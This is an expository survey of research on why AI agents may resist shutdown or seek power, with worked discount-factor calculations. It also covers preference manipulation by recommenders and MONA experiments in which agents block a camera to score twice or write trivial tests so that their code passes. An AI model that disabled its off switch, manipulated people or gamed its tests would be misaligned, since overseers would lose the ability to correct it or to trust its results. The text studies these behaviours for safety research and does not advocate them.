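Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, but at each step there is a 1% chance that people will shut it down permanently. The agent can give up one step's reward to disable its off switch, which removes this risk for good. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when disabling the switch gives the agent a higher expected return.

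If the agent leaves the switch alone, it is still running after t steps with probability 0.99ᵗ, so its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ). If it disables the switch, it loses the first reward but receives all the later ones, for a return of γ/(1 − γ).

| γ | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Highest extra cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | none |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
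| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

If disabling the switch carries no extra penalty, it increases the agent's discounted return only when the discount factor γ is above 1/(1+√p), where p is the chance of shutdown per step. For p = 1%, this threshold is about 0.909.

The effective horizon at the threshold is 1 + 1/√p, or 11 steps, although the agent can expect to run for 100. The square root appears because a longer horizon increases both the reward lost in a shutdown and the number of steps at which the agent faces the risk. For a horizon of H steps, each is about H, so the switch lowers the agent's return by about pH² as long as the risk is small. With a risk of one in a million per step, the threshold horizon is 1,001 steps.

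Saklakov assumes that an attempt to disable the switch always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.99 would still try whenever its chance of success was above 51%. In Saklakov's model, people who foresee that the agent would gain from disabling the switch do better to shut the agent down first, so stable cooperation is impossible.

Designers can also use the discount factor to represent the risk that a robot's run will end, as with the fragile vacuum cleaner and γ = 0.99. This gives the robot no reason to reduce the risk, because every action, including cutting the wire to the off switch, multiplies the value of the future by the same 0.99. A robot that earns 1 per step has a return of 100, but if it spends the first step cutting the wire and earns nothing for that step, its return is 99.

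The agent has an incentive to prevent shutdown when the model makes the risk of shutdown depend on the agent's actions. If the risk is 1% per step and cutting the shutdown wire removes it, cutting the wire raises the effective discount factor from 0.99γ to γ. This is transition-dependent discounting in which the agent can choose the discount. Designers can't remove the incentive just by calling the risk a discount, because an agent that learns from runs that actually end in shutdown can learn which actions prevent it.

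### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

The agent above earns reward only while it is running. Turner and colleagues ask, more generally, what share of all possible rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can switch itself off for good or enter the kitchen. From the kitchen it can go to the bedroom, and it can stay in either room indefinitely, but it can't return to the corridor. The reward depends only on the state. Being off is a state with its own reward, which the robot keeps receiving forever.

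If a reward makes switching off strictly better than entering the kitchen, being off must have a higher reward than the kitchen, because otherwise the robot could do at least as well by staying in the kitchen. Swapping the rewards of these two states makes staying in the kitchen better than being off, so the robot should go in. Every reward that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours the kitchen, and no two rewards share a partner, because swapping back recovers the original. So among all the ways of rearranging the same numbers over the states, at least as many favour the kitchen as favour switching off.

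With the bedroom included, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Switching off is best in three of them when γ is below 0.5, but in only two when γ is above 0.5. The best choice changes for the assignment that gives 2 to being off, 1 to the kitchen and 3 to the bedroom. A patient robot spends a step in the kitchen to reach the bedroom, while an impatient one switches itself off.

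Turner and colleagues prove the general version for every γ. Their proof requires the futures that follow one action to include a copy of the futures that follow the other, with the states relabelled. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to satisfy. The copy has to match at every step, so corresponding states must take the same time to reach.

With average reward, only the agent's long-run behaviour matters, so a much weaker condition is enough. If a robot can reach 99 rooms and stay in any of them, switching off is optimal only if being off has the highest of the 100 rewards. If the rewards all differ, that happens in 1% of the ways to arrange them. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even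 though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

Turner and colleagues prove this more general result about shutdown only for average reward. For any single reward, Blackwell's theorem extends it to discounting. If switching off doesn't maximise average reward, it isn't optimal for any γ close enough to 1. But no single γ is close enough for all rewards. If being off is worth 2, the kitchen 1 and the bedroom 2.01, the robot avoids switching off only when γ is above 0.99. They also conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

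They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over a range of possible rewards

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer change, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. The kitchen has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the higher of two such numbers.

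Optimal actions don't always lead to more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent with γ near 1 chooses between states with power 3/4 and 2/3, but going to the state with more power is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because power averages the size of the best return, while the probability of being optimal counts only how often an action is best. Power also depends on what the agent knows how to do. A state that can lead to many good outcomes is of little use to an agent that hasn't learned how to reach them, and Turner and colleagues define a version of power for such agents.

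Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. The theorems also give equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward, although designers choose rewards with some care. The researchers note both limits and say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power.

### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Training rules out many of the rewards in that count, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only goals compatible with it. They assume that the agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the specified one. A goal is compatible with training if all the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal for that goal.

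Several goals usually pass this test. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both passed. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent enters a new state from which it can never return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so every rearrangement of them is also compatible with that behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once.

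As before, the proof swaps rewards between states. It starts with a goal that favours shutdown and exchanges the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. If the agent's discounted number of visits to that state is above 1, the agent now does better by going there than by shutting down. With n such states, the swaps turn each goal that favours shutdown into n goals that don't, and no two goals that favour shutdown produce the same one. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

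The discount factor determines n. Suppose a robot enters an unfamiliar corridor with 100 rooms, one step apart, and can stop in any of them. If it goes to the kth room and stays there, it makes γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ) discounted visits to that room.

| γ | Rooms with more than one discounted visit | Minimum share of goals that avoid shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% |

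Krakovna and Kramar turn these shares into probabilities by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the high γ and the complete break between the training states and the new ones. Equal likelihood is doubtful, because a network may be much more likely to learn some compatible goals than others.

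### Patience and the shutdown button

A second line of work starts from an agent's preferences instead of its reward. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with a shutdown button. It should shut down when people press the button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard to achieve, and the third is about patience. It assumes that a number represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and it has these conditions:

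- Only these numbers and the time of shutdown matter to the agent.
- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive and complete.
- It is patient in at least some cases, which means that it will accept a loss at an earlier step for a large enough gain later, and will refuse an early gain that causes a large enough loss later.

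The proof compares four histories. In "continue", the agent carries on as normal. "Stop" is the same until some step, when people press the button. In "invest", the agent makes a small sacrifice early on and gains more after that step. In "splurge", it takes a small extra gain early on and loses more after that step. A patient agent prefers "invest" to "continue", and "continue" to "splurge".

By completeness, the agent likes *continue* at least as much as *stop*, or the reverse. In the first case it prefers *invest* to *stop*, so it will accept an early loss to keep the button unpressed. In the second case it prefers *stop* to *splurge*, so it will forgo an early gain to get the button pressed. The more patient the agent is, the larger the early sacrifice it will make.

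In Thornley's example, an agent maximises the discounted number of facts it discovers. It can discover 50 facts at the first step and then shut down, or spend the first step preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts at the second. It prevents the shutdown whenever 101γ is more than 50, so a γ of about 0.5 is enough. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts at the first step to do this. An agent that stands to lose more than one step would give up much more. In the opening calculation, with γ = 0.999, removing a 1% risk of shutdown at each step is worth more than 900 times the reward for one step.

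One remedy is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that this can give real assurance. An agent can interfere in many ways, for example by hiding its behaviour, misleading people, making threats or building a decoy button. Training against some of these may teach it to avoid only those. The dislike may also be too weak. If it enters the opening calculation as a penalty equal to 10 steps of reward, it is enough at γ = 0.95 but far too small at γ = 0.99.

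Another remedy is to make the agent impatient by discounting its reward heavily. Thornley calls this promising but says that impatience also makes agents less useful. For example, an agent that cares only about the next step would appear to flail wildly if each step were a fraction of a second.

The trade-off may be less strict than this suggests. Results on transferring optimal policies between discount factors show that an agent with γ = 0 can still act with foresight if its reward already reflects long-term effects. Myopic training tries to use this, but whoever provides that reward must not reward the agent for protecting itself.

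### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley's proof needs completeness to place "stop" somewhere in the ranking. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes giving up completeness and keeping patience. The agent would have preferences only between histories with the same number of steps before shutdown, and would choose at random between histories where that number differs.

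Thornley's agent never prefers a longer history to a shorter one, or the reverse, however much either is improved. As with the walk on the beach and the breakfast, these gaps differ from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer whichever option was slightly improved.

An agent that chose at random between accepting and resisting shutdown would be unsafe. But in practice an agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries that give every length some probability. For these choices, Thornley adds the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if you don't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel picks for you, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. So an agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to change that length.

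Thornley illustrates this with an agent that only wants to make paperclips.

| | Paperclips made if it stops after step 1 | Total if it stops after step 2 | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. If it discounts the two paperclips it makes at the second step, it compares 1 + 0.2γ for allowing shutdown with 1.8γ for resisting, so it resists when γ is above 0.625. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both columns, so this agent allows it whatever the value of γ.

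This kind of reasoning can lead people to very bad decisions. Suppose a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether the windscreen ends up broken or intact, you would rather have kept the money. But paying makes an intact windscreen much more likely, so you should pay. Thornley replies that you prefer an intact windscreen to a broken one, whereas the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one.

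From further conditions, Thornley derives the stronger property that the agent behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown at any step. The risk can then be treated as part of γ again. The agent may know that cutting the wire would keep it running longer, but it chooses as if the risk were fixed.

The guarantee applies only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off than allowing it for at least one length and better off for none. Designers therefore have to ensure that the agent always has a way of allowing shutdown that meets this condition.

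The agent also has to learn to choose at random between trajectory lengths. Ordinary training in an MDP doesn't require this, because an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Thornley proposes giving the agent less reward if it keeps choosing the same length, while preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. The method worked well when Thornley and colleagues tested it on simple reinforcement learning agents. This is some evidence that it is practical, but it doesn't show that a much more capable agent would learn the same disposition.

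Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that each look acceptable and end up paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then fill in the gaps in its preferences to prevent this. Thornley answers that it can instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a designer only needs an agent that can do it.

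### From the theorems to real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the inference from power-seeking theorems to catastrophe. Money is useful for almost any goal, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. Even if power is useful for many goals, predicting a catastrophe requires showing that many agents would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

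Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish this. Power in their sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to benefit people. Their result on shutdown might explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it doesn't show that an agent would try. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could leave an agent with fewer options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

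A second criticism uses an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within the network, doing things like counting sheep, but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most rewards favour entering it. If real agents would do so, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. If agents would instead treat all of Dreamland much like being off, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

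A defender of the theorems could accept the second option and count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. To an agent that wants paperclips, every state in Dreamland is worth the same as being off, while the states outside differ widely in value. This repair seems reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and Thorstad thinks the argument lacks such assumptions.

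The deepest criticism is that counting rearranged rewards doesn't show which rewards an agent is likely to learn. Someone may value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making a crime more likely. Thorstad expects an intelligent agent with reasonably good training to learn better values than a random rearrangement would give it.

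Krakovna and Kramar's theorem addresses part of this, since it keeps the agent's training fixed and rearranges only what training did not determine. But they assume that each remaining goal is equally likely, which is the kind of assumption Thorstad rejects. Thorstad also argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely as systems train on more varied data, and reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer, refused to give people tumours to speed up its research. However, a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent would act.

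The calculation at the start of this section and Thornley's third theorem don't rely on counting rewards. A reward of 1 per step while the agent runs is enough to give it an incentive to disable its off switch. Thorstad's point about competing values still applies, because an agent that cares about people may place a large penalty on resisting them. In Saklakov's model with γ = 0.99, this penalty has to exceed 48.7 steps of reward to outweigh the incentive.

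Another objection is that a trained agent may not pursue its reward. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge this possibility and cite Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The resulting network may have useful habits without predicting its reward or trying to increase it. For example, the vacuum cleaner that never tried quiet mode was rewarded for clean rooms, but it learned to always use turbo.

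If this objection is right, the discount factor used in training also needn't match how patient the trained agent is. An agent trained with a high γ might not plan far ahead, and one trained with a low γ might have picked up habits that serve long-term ends. This weakens the case for expecting trained agents to resist shutdown, but it also makes a short training horizon less reassuring.

The objection has less force against a planner that searches ahead with an explicit reward, which does compute returns, and against a Q-learning agent, which estimates them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has a goal, but it doesn't have to be the training reward. Thornley's theorems apply to any trained agent whose choices satisfy their conditions, regardless of where its preferences came from. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network satisfies those conditions.

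### Influence over people

If people's preferences can change, an agent can increase its reward by changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with an MDP that includes a person's state of mind. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action may be rewarded differently in different states of mind. The agent influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing.

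In their main example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later exposure at 100. If the system's reward at each step is Bob's judgement at that step, influencing him is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps. If doing nothing is worth 0, the discounted value of influence is −100 + 100γ/(1−γ), which is positive when γ is above 0.5.

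Carroll and colleagues consider deterministic environments in which an agent can permanently change a person's preferences. They prove that if the best average reward the agent can get after the change is higher than the best it can get without it, then making the change is optimal for any long enough horizon. A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent that optimises over five steps can't learn to carry out a ten-step plan to change someone's mind.

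However, some kinds of influence increase the return only over a short horizon. Clickbait attracts attention now but makes users trust the recommendations less. Suppose a good recommendation gives a reward of 2 at every visit. Clickbait gives 4 once, after which the user gives only 1 per visit, whatever the system shows. The discounted return is 2/(1−γ) for good recommendations and 4 + γ/(1−γ) for clickbait, so clickbait has the higher return when γ is below 2/3. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

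A system that could both turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and show him clickbait would have no safe discount factor. It would gain from the first above 0.5 and from the second below 2/3. With other numbers there might be a safe range between the two thresholds, but to find it designers would have to know the effects of each kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove all incentives to influence people.

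They therefore also consider changing which preferences are used to judge the outcome. If Bob's initial preferences are used, the system doesn't benefit when he changes his mind. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one. The system may also push people away from the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He will then hate the life, but the assistant will go on encouraging him.

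| Judgement that counts | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each step | Changing Bob pays over more than two steps |
| The person's at the end | Changing Bob pays even over one step |
| The person's at the start | The system may lock in old preferences or pursue them at the person's expense |
| The person's about the next step only | Clickbait is optimal |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find serious drawbacks in all of them. They liken standard training on human feedback to using the person's judgement at the end, because people rate a response after reading it. This creates an incentive for a language model to win raters over by flattering them or hiding information, even though each response is judged on its own.

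The most cautious objective allows the agent to influence people only if its policy ranks above inaction under every reward function they might come to have. This permits help that everyone, including their possible future selves, would welcome. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so in his case it allows only inaction.

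## Experiments that shorten the optimisation horizon

An agent that counts only immediate reward gains nothing from disabling its off switch to collect more reward later. Myopic optimisation tries to produce such agents by crediting each action only with its immediate reward, as when the discount factor γ is 0. Researchers have tested whether agents trained this way behave short-sightedly and whether they can still do useful work.

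### Myopia as a safety property

The idea developed in blog and forum posts. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose whatever an overseer would approve of, and in 2020 Richard Ngo argued against myopic training. A later forum post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, argues that an agent that deceives its designers during training gives up reward now to get more later. An agent that never makes that kind of sacrifice should therefore have no reason to deceive anyone.

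In the post's test case, a button gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that discounts by γ per episode presses it only if γ is below 0.1. The designers want an agent that always presses, because refusing means giving up present reward for future reward, as a deceptive agent would.

The main objection is that myopic training need not produce a myopic agent. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

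Even an agent that cares only about the current episode might refuse to press. If it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, then either both press and it gets 1 − 10 = −9, or neither does and it gets 0. Or suppose every agent after step 1,000 gets the −10, and the agent doesn't know which step it is at. It should refuse if it thinks the chance that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10%. Myopia also doesn't determine what the agent wants. An agent that wants only to leave the button alone right now is perfectly myopic and never presses.

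### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already run a similar test on trained agents. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so cooperation is optimal when γ is above 0.5 and defection when it is below. The agents were trained with γ = 0, so they should have defected. An agent that mostly cooperates is responding to an incentive to raise future reward, which its training should have hidden from it.

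A simple learner that adjusted its action probabilities according to the immediate reward passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these learners cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each one still used γ = 0, but selection favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now increasing their reward.

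Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without any selection, with the agent cooperating about 80–90% of the time. The agent couldn't observe its previous action, so its estimate for each action averaged over both rows of the table. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. If the rows were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed close and the agent kept cooperating. The convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply because it requires the agent to observe the state.

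As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of cooperating. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved predictions of users' clicks but also changed users' interests faster and further.

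One commenter on the forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* cites these results as a reason to doubt that rewarding myopic behaviour can produce a myopic agent, and favours methods that act on the network's internal mechanisms. Another expects ordinary training to favour defection, and selection between whole policies to favour collusion. Krueger and colleagues found roughly this, except in the Q-learning runs.

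### Myopic optimisation with approval

A purely myopic agent is also of little use for most tasks, because it has no reason to take a first step whose benefit comes only later. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing foresight through the reward.

1. The agent takes an action and receives the environment's immediate reward.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it actually leads to.
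3. Training adds the two numbers and makes actions with a high sum more likely.
4. Rewards from later steps never count towards this action. In practice, the program cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes and then applies an ordinary learning algorithm.

The agent can still act with foresight, but that foresight comes from the overseer's approval, just as the vacuum cleaner's foresight at γ = 0 came from a reward that already included the days on the dock. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the trained policy is optimal. If it equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because the training amounts to one round of policy improvement. The first result also implies that if the optimal values are computed from a faulty reward, MONA will learn the same hacks as ordinary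 reinforcement learning.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get a high return, rather than single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action is enough. For example, an agent might cover a sensor and later collect reward that the sensor would have prevented. Ordinary training reinforces covering the sensor because it led to the later reward. Under MONA, covering the sensor has to earn approval when it happens, and it will probably look odd even to an overseer who can't tell what it is for.

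### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues express this as a theorem about causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward in its objective.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, all later states, and the reward from each one counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control these two and the state that its action directly produces, but no later state or reward.

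The proof just follows the arrows, so the theorem is only as reliable as the diagram, which assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem concerns the training objective, so it doesn't rule out a network that pursues long-term plans for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour.

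### A camera and two boxes

Their most controlled experiment, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera in the bottom-right corner watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

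The specified reward is 1 for each box pushed into the hole and −0.01 for every step, with no discounting and at most 50 steps. An agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes therefore earns at least 1.5, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1. The true reward is 1 for the first box but −1 for the second.

The agent plans by value iteration. Its values start at zero, so M sweeps give it a horizon of M steps. One sweep gives MONA, and 50 give ordinary planning. Unlike discounting, this method counts rewards within the horizon in full and ignores later ones.

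Farquhar and colleagues simulated an overseer by computing the optimal policy for the true reward and using its value function as the approval. They added random noise to represent poorer judgement.

With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent didn't learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, agents blocked it from more starting positions. With noisy approval, agents with short horizons often failed to get any box into the hole. As the horizon increased, the outcome changed from failure to intended behaviour, then to reward hacking. This order makes sense because an agent without guidance has to look far enough ahead to see the first box go in, and further to see that blocking the camera lets it score twice. Accurate approval removes the first requirement, but noisy approval removes it only partly.

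Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but its length depended on the hack. In a version with four boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when the hack required more boxes. A designer who doesn't know the hack in advance can't tell how long a horizon is safe, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

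An agent that received no approval at all needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent whose overseer gave very noisy approval.

The contrast between the two methods also appeared when the researchers trained neural networks by trial and error. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
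| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

MONA changes which behaviour training reinforces even after the agent has found the hack. Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always hacked, and in all three runs the agent unlearned the hack under MONA, taking about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA's effect therefore can't be explained only by approval steering the agent away from the hack before it discovers how much reward the hack yields.

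The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task correctly. The results support the mechanism, but they don't show whether a real overseer would give good enough approval on a task nobody knows how to do.

### Tests first, then code

In the programming experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each episode had two steps. The model first wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem, then wrote a program to solve the problem. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

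The setting represents tasks in which people rely on an AI system to help define success. The agent can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial, so that the program it writes next passes easily. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning credited the tests with the program's later score.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and checked the programs against separate, high-quality tests. Ordinary training reached a higher observed score than MONA, but MONA's programs did better on the separate tests.

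One of the problems was to sort a list of numbers. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged. This passed every test and was eight characters shorter than calling Python's sorting function, so the length penalty was 0.016 lower. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant. The MONA agent called the sorting function.

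Trivial tests are also correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoided them. Asked about this in the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the method's developers, said the scoring model probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. In that version, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and the choice between them would depend on the model's initial tendencies.

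MONA's success here therefore relied on an overseer that at least slightly preferred good first steps. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests strange. The comparison between the methods is still fair, since both used the same scoring model. The prompt, which described the agent as a bad programmer, is less natural. Without this description, Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, and Farquhar and colleagues think the prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

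Another two-step experiment involved loan decisions that should have ignored the applicant's nationality. Agents with ordinary training came to rely on nationality despite a monitor, while MONA agents did not. An experiment with simulated auctions was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude, but the bidders tried collusion for a while and then went back to competing, so MONA had no hack to prevent.

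### When approval depends on outcomes

An obvious way to improve approval is to check what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. After the agent's first step, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but it learned to influence the frozen copy's decision, so multi-step hacking returned.

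In the causal diagram, when approval depends on the outcome, a path runs from the action through a later state to the approval, so the agent again has an incentive to control that state. A frozen copy stops the agent from coordinating with its future self, but the agent can still coordinate with the copy.

Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main weakness |
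| --- | --- |
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Excludes plans the overseer can't follow |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | May foresee the reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | May complete a hack without noticing |
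| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Agent finishes the task in reality | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

Ngo objected in 2020 that the overseer's foresight can bring the hack back even when approval doesn't depend on real outcomes. Suppose an agent is writing a novel full of propaganda for AI. If the overseer imagines the finished book and is won over by it, the agent earns approval for the first paragraph. Lindner agrees that the policy that earns the most approval from such an overseer could include long-term manipulation, but thinks training is unlikely to find that policy, since each early step would have to look better than an honest one.

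Filan replied with a story in which small steps do lead there. An agent that makes chemicals happens to produce one that makes the overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer foresees giving it a good rating and so approves now, which encourages a stronger dose next time. Lindner had no answer to this story but doubted that such cases are common. Filan argued that approval is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward at all, or foresees it and recognises the hack, but dangerous if the overseer predicts the good result without predicting how it comes about. Prediction markets are therefore risky, as is approving a plan that hands the work to another optimiser, such as a company or a program.

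### Hacks within a single step

In the programming task, the agent can also cheat in the second step alone, by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner says this sometimes happened, more often with ordinary training than with MONA, and that the length penalty limited it. Flattery by a chatbot is another single-step hack that MONA does not protect against.

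Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead people in one step than in ten. This depends on the size of the step, which can be as large as writing a whole program or as small as writing one reply. They advise designers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, though this may severely constrain a very capable agent.

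Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give an example of a hack that doesn't need a long horizon. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small gridworlds. In one, Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with a specified return of about 22 and a true return near 0.

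Completing laps would have earned about 50 on the specified reward, so the models were hacking the reward and still scoring poorly on it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to exploration, since the models found the nearby reward at once and never tried a full lap. An algorithm that assigned credit to individual steps made no difference in the two other gridworlds where they tested it. The agents received no approval and trained on the return of whole episodes, so these experiments don't test MONA. But a shorter horizon alone would give the agents even less reason to try a lap, just as it can make a recommender more likely to choose clickbait.

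### What a shorter horizon costs

By design, MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The researchers think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

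Filan, who follows computer Go, is less pessimistic. Commentators at the time found the move unusual but not foolish, so a strong overseer might have given it some approval. To measure the lost performance, Filan suggests training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as the approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects MONA to allow clearly superhuman performance in some areas, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written.

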